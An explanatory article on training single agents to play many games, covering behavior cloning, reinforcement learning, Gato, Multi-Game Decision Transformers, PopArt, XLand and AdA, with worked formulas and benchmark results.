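# Training one agent to play many games and follow instructions

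## What it means for one agent to play many games

A generalist agent is a single program that acts in many games or tasks using one set of learned weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Most famous game-playing systems were specialists. AlphaGo played Go, AlphaStar played StarCraft II and OpenAI Five played Dota 2. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats strength within one game and transfer to another as separate achievements.

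Interest in generalist agents grew after Gato (2022), a single network that imitated play in dozens of games. Games appeal to researchers partly because they offer varied worlds where mistakes do no real harm. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMA, a Google DeepMind project to train agents that follow written instructions in 3D games. The team notes that it can restart a game if an agent crashes a spaceship, and hopes that what it learns will carry over to robotics.

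### From pixels to key presses

One example is chopping down a tree in Minecraft, a game whose world is made of breakable cubes. This is a standard task in *MineRL* (2019), a collection of recorded human play with matching tasks, because every tool in the game requires wood. The player has to find a tree, walk up to it, face the trunk and hold down the left mouse button until a block breaks and yields a log.

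An agent's observation is what it receives at each moment. In *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (2023), this is the 640×360 image that a human player would see, refreshed 20 times a second. The action is what the agent sends back in that twentieth of a second, namely which keys and buttons are down and how far the mouse moves. The policy is the learned function that maps observations to actions. Researchers write it π(a | o), the probability of choosing action a after observation o. If the task is to chop down a tree and the tree is at the left edge of the screen, a good policy puts most of its probability on moving the mouse left. Once the trunk is in the centre, pressing the forward key becomes likely, and once the trunk is within reach, holding down the left mouse button does. A single image may not show which way things are moving, so many policies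 also use earlier observations. The Atari network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) received the last four frames.

One way to obtain such a policy is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a reward. MineRL gives a reward of 1 for each unit of wood and ends the episode at 64. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

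G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.997, a log that arrives five seconds later (100 steps) counts for 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 0.74, of a log now. But an untrained agent presses keys more or less at random, so it rarely holds a button down long enough to break anything. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) used a modified block-breaking setting for this reason in the Minecraft experiments in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*.

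Behavior cloning needs no reward. Researchers record people playing and train the policy to predict the action the person took at each recorded image. The policy learns to chop trees, for example, because the players chopped them. Demonstrations contain purposeful behavior that random exploration would find only slowly, but the policy also picks up the players' uneven skill. Abi Raad and colleagues found that prediction accuracy on unseen recordings correlated at most weakly with performance beyond the most basic skills, so researchers have to run the agent in the game to judge how well it plays.

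Neither method so far involves language. An agent that has only been rewarded for collecting wood will chop trees regardless of the instruction. An instruction-conditioned policy, π(a | o, g), receives a written goal g as an extra input and should act differently when the goal changes, say from "chop down a tree" to "pick a flower". Abi Raad and colleagues point out that an agent in a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot can guess what to do without using the instruction. A proper test therefore uses several different instructions from the same starting point.

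### One algorithm, one network, or a new game

The phrase "one agent plays many games" covers three claims that need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, the games share only a learning algorithm. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, a method in which a network estimates from screen pixels how much future reward each action will bring. The same architecture, algorithm and settings worked on seven Atari games, except that Space Invaders needed different frame-skipping because the usual setting made the lasers invisible. But each game had its own training run, and a network trained for one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues, takes algorithm reuse much further. It learns a world model, a simulator that predicts what follows from an action, and improves its policy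 on imagined sequences inside that model. A single configuration handled more than 150 tasks, including 57 Atari games, robot control and Minecraft, where it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data. Still, DreamerV3 learns a separate world model and policy for each task, so the skill it learns on one does not carry over to another.

A stronger claim, made for Gato, is that one set of weights plays all the games in the training collection. Sharing weights lets practice in one game improve play in another, but it can also make play worse, which researchers call negative transfer. A large enough network could in principle store fifty unrelated skills, so shared weights alone are little evidence that the agent could play a fifty-first game.

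The strongest claim is about that fifty-first game. A game is held out if the agent's action training included neither play data nor rewards from it. Success in such a game is evidence of transfer, but Luo and colleagues caution that it may reflect navigation and object-handling skills that many games share, without any reasoning about unfamiliar rules.

### How new is the test?

Between repeating a training episode and entering a strange game there are several intermediate steps.

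| What is new | In the tree example | What the agent can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The same forest, facing away from the trees | Map, rules, controls and goal |
| Instruction | "Build a fence" after training on other tasks | The game itself |
| Map or mode | An unfamiliar landscape, or a mode with more enemies | Most rules and controls |
| Game | Another survival game with its own trees and axes | General habits of the genre |
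| Genre | A racing game or a card game | Very little beyond screen and controls |

The Double Q-learning experiments tested the top row by starting Atari agents from positions in expert human play. The second row is a held-out task, which the agent did not train on, in a game that it did train on. The order of the rows is only a rough guide to difficulty because, as Luo and colleagues observe, a new mode can change the rules substantially, while two different games may share controls and objectives.

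At any of these steps, researchers can test the model zero-shot, with no further training on the target, or after fine-tuning, which trains it further on the narrower target. The two tests can give very different results, as an early experiment on Atari shows.

In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN in the default mode of four Atari games for 50 million frames, then tested it in alternative modes that came with the original cartridges. In Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. One alternative mode has the same graphics as the default, but some cars speed up and slow down. The trained agent scored 15.8 there, against 29.9 for an agent trained in that mode from scratch. In a Space Invaders mode where the protective shields drift from side to side, the trained agent scored 259, against 754 for one trained from scratch.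 A person who had learned to cross the road by going up and avoiding cars would hardly notice such changes, so DQN had evidently learned something narrower.

Fine-tuning partly restored these policies' performance. After 50 million more frames in the altered Freeway mode, the score rose to 31.4. In a harder mode with buses and faster traffic, it rose from 0.2 to 22.5, while an agent trained only on that mode for 100 million frames reached 7.5. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that much of this gain came from the agent having already learned simply to move up. In Hero, a maze game, the earlier training hurt performance. The fine-tuned agent scored 497 in one mode, while an agent trained from scratch in that mode for the same number of frames as the fine-tuning scored 1,425. Adding regularization, which makes a network less likely to memorize its training data, during the original training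 raised the fine-tuned Hero score to 4,105, though scores varied widely between runs.

Some of these modes may simply be harder, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on games that were made easier or changed only slightly. They altered 15 Atari games, for example by stopping all the cars in Freeway, and compared agents with more than 120 non-expert players. Each player practised the original version of one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. People improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. The most robust conventional agent, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Pong suggests why, because agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the computer opponent's paddle, which follows the ball. When the opponent stood still,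 the agents played worse.

Agents handle new levels better when their training is more varied. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which an algorithm generates each level. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, agents trained on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in Atari. They got through the first several and seemed to be learning the game, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Larger networks did better on new levels. All these agents trained on one game at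 a time, so the results leave open whether training on many games would produce more robust skills.

### What the agent's hands are

Two agents can both "chop a tree" and have solved quite different problems, depending on how they connect to the game.

Through a programming interface, an agent sends commands such as "go to the nearest log" and may read its inventory as text, so it doesn't have to find the tree on screen or steer towards it. Some agents combine this approach with ordinary controls. *JARVIS-1* (2023) moves through Minecraft with keys and mouse but replaces the fiddly crafting menus with single ready-made commands. In a NetHack study that Luo and colleagues describe, giving agents a library of coded skills nearly tripled their zero-shot progress compared with elementary actions.

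The alternative is native controls, the inputs a human player uses. A gamepad has two sticks and a limited set of buttons, and in most 3D games one stick moves the character while the other turns the camera. That convention should make it easier for an agent to reuse control habits from one game in another. But a gamepad has no pointer, which makes menus slow to use, and some computer games do not support gamepads.

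Keyboard and mouse controls work with the widest range of computer games but require the most precision. The Minecraft agent in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) chooses among 20 buttons and a two-dimensional mouse movement 20 times a second. Mouse movement turns the character's head during play and moves the cursor in menus, so the agent needs to make both large movements and tiny corrections. Its designers therefore divided mouse movement into steps that are fine near zero and coarser further out. Abi Raad and colleagues accepted the difficulty of keyboard and mouse control because new games then need no custom connection and agents can learn directly from recordings of people playing.

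An agent's success rate also depends on whether the game pauses while the model computes its next move, as it does in many tests. Luo and colleagues report an experiment with 100 generated minigames in which GPT-6 Astra passed 75% when the games paused and 9% when they ran in real time. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which condition applied.

### Deciding whether it worked

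The most direct way to check whether an agent has completed "chop down a tree" is to look for a new log in the inventory using the game's internal state. Research environments expose this information, but commercial games generally do not, so the SIMA team also used software that reads on-screen text. In Valheim, a Norse-themed survival game, a message appears when the player picks up wood, so the software can easily check "collect wood". For tasks that on-screen text cannot verify, such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", the team showed videos to human raters, typically five per video, each with at least 16 hours of experience in the game. Raters had to fail an agent that did irrelevant things first, even if it completed the task afterwards. *SIMA 2* (2025), which covers the successor agent built around a large language model, describes the same three kinds of check.

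Atari games keep their own score, but the scales differ so much that averaging raw points would be meaningless: Pong stops at 21 and Asterix runs into the hundreds of thousands. The usual remedy is the human-normalized score:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The normalized score is 0 for random play and 1, or 100%, for the reference human. In Hafner and colleagues' results for Breakout, random play scores 2, the human 30 and DreamerV3 384, so DreamerV3's normalized score is (384 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 13.6, or 1,364%. This figure depends heavily on the choice of human. If the world record of 864 replaces the human score of 30, DreamerV3's normalized score is 44%.

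Averaging scores across many games can also hide an agent's failures on individual games. As a percentage of human level, DreamerV3 scores 1,364% on Breakout, 114% on Pong and 39% on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of long searches for rare rewards. The mean of the three is 506% and the median is 114%, so a reader who saw only those summaries would not know that the agent is far below human level on one game. Full benchmarks have the same problem. When agents had only about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, DreamerV3's mean was 125%, but its median was 49%, less than half of human level. The choice of summary can also change which agent ranks higher. IRIS led a rival agent, TWM, on the mean (105% to 96%) but trailed it on the median (29% to 51%).

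In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) explain how the mean and the median can each distort results across many games. A few games with extreme scores can dominate the mean, while the median stays the same even if the agent scores zero on nearly half the games. The median also remains considerably uncertain after 50 training runs, and most papers report only 3 to 10. They recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, with an interval showing how much it might change if someone repeated the training.

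## Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer: one network imitating dozens of games

Before Gato, researchers training one network to play many Atari games usually used reinforcement learning, and the shared network tended to play worse than networks trained on one game each. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) described a system in which many copies of an agent play at once and send recordings to a central learner. The learner has often updated the network by the time a recording arrives, so a correction called V-trace gives less weight to actions that the current version would be less likely to take. They trained one network on 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of each and no label identifying the game. Its median human-normalized score was 59.7% and its mean was 176.9%. Separate networks trained on the same number of frames per game had a mean of 957.6%.

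Sharing helped on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks in a 3D world. The shared network averaged 49.4% and the separate networks 44.5%, with gains on laser tag and on tasks that involve language. Part of that lead came from automatic tuning of the training settings; without it, the shared network scored 46.5%. Negative transfer is a much bigger problem on Atari because most Atari games look different from one another and follow different rules, while the DMLab tasks have the same camera and controls.

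### How large scores crowd out other games

One cause of the trouble is arithmetic. Agents like IMPALA learn a policy together with a value estimate v(s), a prediction of the return from situation s. After each stretch of play, training compares the estimate with the return G that followed:

change in value weights ∝ (G − v(s)) ∇v(s)

Here ∇v(s) is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate. The policy's update contains a similar error term. If a game awarded 100 times as many points for everything, its errors and therefore its updates would be about 100 times as large, and that game would mostly determine how the shared weights change.

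Researchers commonly limit each reward to between −1 and 1, but this changes the goal. A 10-point target and a 1,000-point target then count the same, so the agent learns to score often instead of scoring highly. Some of the imbalance between games also remains, because games with frequent rewards still produce larger returns than games with rare ones, and returns grow as the agent improves.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, rescaled the returns of each game separately. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and a running mean square ν of a game's returns, from which it computes their spread σ:

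μ ← (1 − β)μ + βG

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βG²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

With β = 0.0003, these averages change slowly. The network's last layer outputs a normalized value n(s) = w·f(s) + b, where f(s) is the vector of features from the earlier layers. The value in game points is v(s) = σn(s) + μ, and the training error is (G − μ)/σ − n(s), which has a similar size in every game. The adjustment matters because the averages differ widely between games. When Hessel and colleagues trained with full rewards, μ passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never went above 15 in Bowling.

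Normalizing creates a new difficulty. Whenever μ and σ change, every value estimate in that game would shift, even though the network had learned nothing new about it. PopArt cancels the shift by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

If μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs n = 2, the estimate is 5 × 2 + 10 = 20 points. If μ then rises to 20 and σ to 10, the new weights change the output to n = 0, and the estimate is still 10 × 0 + 20 = 20 points.

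PopArt raised the median score over the 57 games from 59.7% to 110.7%. With unclipped rewards, the median was 107.0% with PopArt and 0.3% for plain IMPALA, which learned nothing on at least half the games. PopArt also enlarges the network by giving each game its own value output. A version with these separate outputs but no normalization did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the larger network alone does not explain the gain. The policy never receives the game's identity, but Hessel and colleagues tested it on the same Atari games it had trained on.

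### Gato turns everything into one sequence

Imitation avoids the problem of score sizes differing between games. When a network learns to predict the next button press, its error depends on the probability it gave to the right button, whatever the game's scoring system. Hessel and colleagues suggested that having errors on a similar scale across tasks may explain why training on many tasks at once was more common outside reinforcement learning.

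In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to 604 tasks. Their agent, Gato, has 1.2 billion parameters (weights) and is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence from the tokens before it, so Gato's designers had to convert very different kinds of data into tokens.

| Data | How Gato represents it |
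|---|---|
| Text | Word pieces, numbered 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Patches of 16×16 pixels, each converted into a list of numbers by a small network |
| Button presses | Whole numbers from 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint angles and torques | Values between −1 and 1, rounded into 1,024 equal bins and numbered 32,000 to 33,023 |

A joint reading of 0.25, for example, falls in bin 640 and becomes token 32,640. For an Atari game, the sequence contains the patches of one screen, a separator, the button press that followed, then the patches of the next screen, and so on. To play, Gato receives the current screen, generates an action token and sends the matching button press to the game, which returns a new screen.

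Its training loss is the usual one for language models with an added mask:

L = −Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_(l−1))

The sum runs over every position l in the sequence. The mask m(l) is 1 if token s_l is text or an action and 0 if it is an image patch or another observation, so the network is not trained to predict the next screen. On control tasks, training with this loss is behavior cloning. If the recorded player pressed "fire" and Gato had given that button a probability of 0.5, the step adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds 0.11.

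Most of the demonstrations came from specialist reinforcement learning agents, so Gato still required training an expert for each game. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. To help Gato tell similar-looking tasks apart, they put part of another episode from the same task before a quarter of the training sequences. In tests, Gato by default received the opening of a successful demonstration, which identified the task without a written instruction.

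On a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert scores 100%, Gato reached at least 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters. In Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks, it passed 50% on 44 of 45 tasks and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. On Atari, it matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 games.

A network the same size as Gato but trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. In the other seven, the agents that supplied its demonstrations had also scored below human level. Reed and colleagues took the gap between the two networks as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. Interference between tasks could also explain the gap, as could less practice at Atari, which made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data.

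### New tasks for Gato

Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from training to test whether Gato's experience would help it learn new ones. They fine-tuned a smaller version, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. They compared it with networks pretrained only on the same family of tasks, only on images and text, or not at all.

Training on all the data gave the best results on two tasks that need no vision, swinging up a pole on a cart and assembling parts with a robot arm. On the third task, collecting apples in a 3D world, training on other tasks in that world was enough to approach the maximum reward. Training on captions and text also helped there, perhaps because the 3D scenes look somewhat like photographs.

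The Atari game Boxing was the only arcade game held out from training, and pretraining did not help the network learn it. The network that started from random weights seemed to learn better than every pretrained one, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. One game is a small sample, but this is the closest test of whether practice in dozens of games makes another game easier to learn.

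Gato's robot results support that hope more. The only robot-arm stacking in its training data was of red blocks on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A behavior-cloning baseline trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts.

All these tests changed Gato's weights. Ideally, Gato would instead have copied a demonstration of a new game from its prompt, much as a language model can pick up a pattern from examples. But it could attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time. The stacking robot's two cameras produce 128×128-pixel images that together divide into 128 patches, each taking one token, so Gato could attend to at most seven timesteps, or about a third of a second at the robot's 20 steps per second. In early experiments on new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration gave no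 significant improvement over using no prompt.

### Asking for a high score

Gato depended on good demonstrations because it copied whatever it saw. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, had already proposed a way to learn from mixed play. They labelled every moment of a recording with its return-to-go, the total reward still to come in that episode, and trained a transformer on sequences of the form

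return-to-go, observation, action, return-to-go, observation, action, …

In return conditioning, the network learns which actions tend to precede high point totals and which precede low ones. At test time a person asks for a high total, say 90, and if the agent earns 10 points, the request drops to 80. In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph. When they asked for the highest possible return, it produced the shortest paths.

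On Atari, with a separate model trained for each game, the benefit of asking for a high return varied. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it raised the Breakout score from 138.9 under plain behavior cloning to 267.5, although results differed widely between runs. In Q*bert it made no real difference, with a score of 15.4 compared with 17.3 under behavior cloning.

A single model for many games makes the request harder to choose, since a return of 90 is reasonable in one game and impossible in another. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, had the model propose the return itself. They placed the return after the observation, so that the network first looks at the screen and predicts how many points are likely to follow. Left alone, it would predict typical returns, including those of beginners. Lee and colleagues therefore tilt the prediction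 toward high values:

P(R | expert, history) ∝ P(R | history) × exp(κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low))

The first factor is the model's predicted probability of the return R. The second is how likely a return of R is to come from expert play, and κ sets the strength of the tilt. "Multi-Game Decision Transformers" used κ = 10 and returns from −20 to 100, with each reward clipped to between −1 and 1. At every time step, the agent draws a return from the tilted distribution and then chooses an action that fits it.

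Suppose only three returns are possible in some situation, and the model considers the lowest most likely.

| Return | Model's prediction | Weight | After the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 12.2 | 5% |
| 40 | 35% | 148.4 | 35% |
| 70 | 5% | 1,808 | 60% |

The weight for a return of 40 is exp(10 × 60/120) = exp(5) = 148.4. Multiplying each prediction by its weight gives 7.3, 51.9 and 90.4, and dividing each product by their sum, about 149.7, gives the last column. Suppose players moved left 20% of the time when 10 points followed, 50% when 40 followed and 90% when 70 followed. An agent that only imitated the players would move left 34% of the time, but with the reweighted predictions it would do so 73% of the time.

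The model's own prediction keeps the requested return realistic. If the model gave a return of 100 a one-in-a-million chance, the tilt would raise that chance to less than one in 5,000. Lee and colleagues also discard low-ranked options before drawing a return, a step this example leaves out. The tilt applies only during play, so they could train the network by ordinary next-token prediction.

### Forty-one games in one model

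Lee and colleagues trained their models on recordings of DQN agents learning 41 Atari games, from the agents' first clumsy attempts to their best play. The recordings contained 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens. The largest model had 200 million parameters and processed four frames at a time.

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's interquartile mean across the 41 games was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the recordings it learned from. Behavior cloning with the same architecture did worse in 31 of the 41 games. In a test with a 40-million-parameter model, behavior cloning improved when trained on only the best tenth of the recordings, but the Decision Transformer did better when trained on all of them. This supports the idea that return conditioning lets a model learn from bad play without imitating it.

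Specialists trained on one game each still had the highest overall score. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer also did very badly in some games, which its average score doesn't show. It scored 5 points in Bank Heist, where a shared network trained by live reinforcement learning scored 1,069, and about 1,000 in Video Pinball, where the other network scored more than 85,000. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 291 and the other network scored 33.

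Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of five held-out games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. Each copy was trained on 1% of the recordings available for its game. Of the pretrained models they compared, the Decision Transformer did best on all five games. It also beat a model trained from scratch on the same 1%, but that model used a different method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), so this comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the method. A CQL model pretrained on the other 41 games also did better than one trained from scratch, which is clearer evidence that pretraining helped. Unlike Gato's result on Boxing, this suggests that training on some Atari games can help a model learn others.

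Larger versions of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer performed better on the training games and, after fine-tuning, on the new games. The 40-million-parameter model averaged 95% of human level over five training runs, while the larger model reached 126% in a single run. CQL did not improve with size, and its larger versions did much worse on the new games.

### Would a bigger model have been enough?

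Reed and colleagues believed that "scaling up and iterating on this same basic approach" would lead to a useful general-purpose agent. They were optimistic partly because, with the same amount of training data, Gato's average performance rose as the model grew from 79 million to 364 million and then 1.18 billion parameters. They had also kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delay. They expected newer architectures to lengthen its memory and online video to supply far more examples of people playing. Lee and colleagues likewise predicted that larger models and larger sets of games would improve performance.

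Gato's scaling curve measures performance only on tasks that were in its training data, and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's covers only its training games and games it had been fine-tuned on. Both curves could keep rising while zero-shot play of new games stayed poor. Neither system showed strong zero-shot play, and Lee and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether zero-shot adaptation was possible.

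Short memory is a plausible obstacle. An Atari game comes without instructions, so a player has to find out what earns points by trying things and remembering what happened. Four frames are enough to show which way a ball is moving, but not to retain the fact that touching a certain object lost the player a life. Asking the model for a high return does not help if it has not learned what earns points in that game. More parameters alone would not fix this, although the longer memory that supporters suggest might. Another remedy is to select what goes into the memory, as the later agent REGENT does by retrieving relevant moments from demonstrations.

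Later work on shared Atari policies also weakened the case that sequence prediction was the only method worth scaling. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) modified CQL, which had failed to improve with model size. The modified method, Scaled Q-learning, uses a larger image network, keeps the magnitude of its internal features fixed, and predicts a probability for each range of returns instead of one average. In preliminary experiments, PopArt-style adaptive normalization had not been enough to close the gap.

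On 40 games, with recordings of good play, Scaled Q-learning scored 114.1% of human level and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer 111.8%, a negligible difference given that the main experiments used one training run each. With recordings from only the first fifth of each DQN agent's training, when play was still weak, the scores were 77.8% and 30.6%. Those recordings averaged 51%, so Scaled Q-learning played better than its training data and the Decision Transformer played worse. This is probably because Q-learning can combine the good parts of different poor games, while return conditioning works best when the data already contain whole stretches of strong play. After fine-tuning on new games, Scaled Q-learning's features also gave more than 80% better performance than those of the earlier methods. However, it needs a separate output layer for each game, so it cannot play an unfamiliar game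 zero-shot.

Interference between games came back when researchers returned to training agents through live play. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained a world model called UniZero on eight Atari games at once. It learned Pong and Hero steadily, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose at first and then collapsed. At the same time, many units in the network stopped responding to any input, which left it less able to learn. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to conflicting updates. Two games conflict when the cosine of the angle between their weight updates, g₁ and g₂, is negative, because a step that helps one game then hurts the other.

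Telling the network which game it was playing sped up learning in the simpler games but did not prevent the damage. A mixture of experts helped most. In this design, each layer contains several small networks and a gate selects a few of them for each input, so Pong and Seaquest can use partly different weights. The resulting agent, ScaleZero, learned 26 Atari games through live play and performed about as well as agents trained on each game separately. That is much closer to specialist level than IMPALA got in 2018, but all 26 games were part of ScaleZero's training.

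## XLand and AdA: reinforcement learning across generated games

The year before Gato, DeepMind trained an agent by trial and error instead of having it imitate recordings of human play. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D game space in which software generates an enormous number of small games for the agent to play. Recordings limit an agent to roughly the games and skills they contain, but a generator can keep supplying new games for as long as training lasts.

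### A goal written as a formula

A task in XLand combines a world, a game and the other players. The world is a walled terrain of square tiles at different heights, joined by ramps. Cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow are scattered over it. Up to three players see the world in first person. Each carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or sends an object or player back to its starting place after three seconds.

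The game gives each player a goal. The generator builds goals from about 200 simple relations, such as being near, on, holding or seeing something. A goal can offer several options, and each option can require several relations at once. One example from Stooke and colleagues is:

(hold(me, purple sphere) ∧ near(me, yellow sphere)) ∨ (near(me, yellow sphere) ∧ see(me, opponent) ∧ ¬hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

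Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The player earns 1 point at every time step in which at least one option is completely true, and 0 otherwise:

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

In this formula, φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if relation j of option i is true in situation s, and 0 if false. A player earns points while standing beside the yellow sphere and holding the purple one. If the player drops the purple sphere, they keep earning points only while an opponent is in view and is not holding the yellow sphere. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so a player can earn at most 900 points on any task.

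The network receives its goal as a grid of numbers that encodes a formula, although DeepMind's announcement of the project, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), describes the goal as text. The network does not see the other players' goals. Its policy also does not receive the reward, so it has to infer from the screen whether it has succeeded.

A terrain of nine by nine tiles can take more than 10¹⁶ forms, and there are more than 10³⁷ two-player games whose goals have three options of three relations each. Training covers a tiny part of this space. According to DeepMind, the final agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps, or more than 800 years of play at normal speed.

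### Choosing what to practise

Most randomly chosen tasks are useless to an agent early in training, because it either cannot score at all or scores whatever it does. The training system tests each proposed task by playing it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It keeps the task if random play earns little and the agent reliably beats random play but does not yet score highly.

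In an example from Stooke and colleagues, a task passes if the agent never scores more than 450 points, the agent beats the random player by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, and the random player averages less than 5 points. A task on which the agent scores between 20 and 200 would pass if random play earned almost nothing. If the agent usually scores zero, the task would fail, but it might pass once the agent has improved.

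The best thresholds change during training, so population-based training adjusts them. Several agents train in parallel, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. The system regularly compares them, and when one agent is at least as good as another on every measure and better overall, it replaces the weaker agent's weights and settings with copies of the stronger agent's. It then makes small random changes to some of the copied settings.

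Stooke and colleagues repeated this process for five generations. Each generation after the first started with new networks. For their first 4 billion steps, these networks trained partly to match the best agent of the previous generation, a technique called distillation. The earlier agents also served as opponents and partners. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for achieving a goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to move things around. From the third generation on, they trained on the ordinary reward.

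Task filtering made the largest difference. In an experiment resembling the third generation, removing only this filter lowered performance by about 65%. Removing population-based training lowered it by about 20%, and replacing the specialized network as well, which weighs the options in a goal separately, lowered it by about another 30%.

### Scoring thousands of different games

Raw points are hard to compare between XLand tasks. One goal may already be met when the episode starts, while another may take most of the episode to reach, so even a perfect player would score very differently on the two. Normalizing by human scores would require people to play thousands of test tasks. Stooke and colleagues instead divided an agent's score on each game by the score of the strongest mixture of agents they had trained for comparison.

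They then reported percentiles, since an average can hide failures. The final agent's 10th percentile was 82%, so it reached at least 82% of the reference score on about nine games in ten. Its median was 112%, but the reference score came from other trained agents, so this does not show that it played better than a person or close to perfectly.

The agent scored at least one point on 95% of the generated test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that they were impossible for people too, for example because they required an uncooperative opponent to pick something up.

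### Hide and seek, and six failures

The harder test used 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. None of them appeared in training. Without further training, the agent scored on 36 of them and averaged 585 of a possible 900 points over the whole set. Scoring on a task is a weak measure of success, because a single rewarded step is enough, and one of the tasks only requires the player to stay where it starts.

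The agent never scored on the other six:

- reaching a cube that was visible but not directly accessible
- leading a player that follows it to a certain floor, in an easy and a hard version
- herding another player towards a set of objects
- using objects to climb to a higher floor
- crossing the wider of two gaps

The generator never produced a training world with a pit that had no way out, so the agents walked into the chasm and got stuck. Stooke and colleagues describe one episode in which an agent did climb without a ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. It is difficult to tell whether the agent was trying to make a ramp or was just moving objects around because nothing else had worked.

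On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the agent earned 39% of the maximum points zero-shot and 77% after 100 million steps of fine-tuning, which took about 30 minutes. Agents trained from scratch for the same time earned 9%, and most of them scored nothing. The fine-tuned agent also learned the easier task of leading a follower.

Stooke and colleagues also tested whether the agent was using its goal by changing the goal partway through an episode in 500 simple tasks, which never happened in training. The agent did almost as well as when its memory was wiped and it started over with the new goal. This is good evidence that the agent's policy depends on its instructions, although the instructions here are formulas.

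In XLand, "game" has a narrow meaning. The hide and seek game there has the same objects, physics and controls as every training game, so it is closer to a held-out task in a familiar game than to an unfamiliar commercial game.

### AdA learns a hidden rule by trying things

The first XLand agent didn't have to work out what earned reward or how objects behaved. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdA, an agent built to work out a game's rules as it plays, as people often have to. The paper added rules to XLand that make some objects disappear and others appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The game can hide all or part of such a rule from the player.

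Suppose the goal is to hold a purple cube, but the world contains none and the rule for making one is hidden. AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds each. In the first, it may push different objects together until a purple cube appears. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory, so in the next trial it can go straight to the right pair.

AdA trains in episodes, each with one to six trials of the same task. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise reward across episodes, which favours agents that explore early and use what they find. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because training produces a policy that can itself learn. During a test the weights stay fixed, so AdA holds everything it learns about the new task in its memory.

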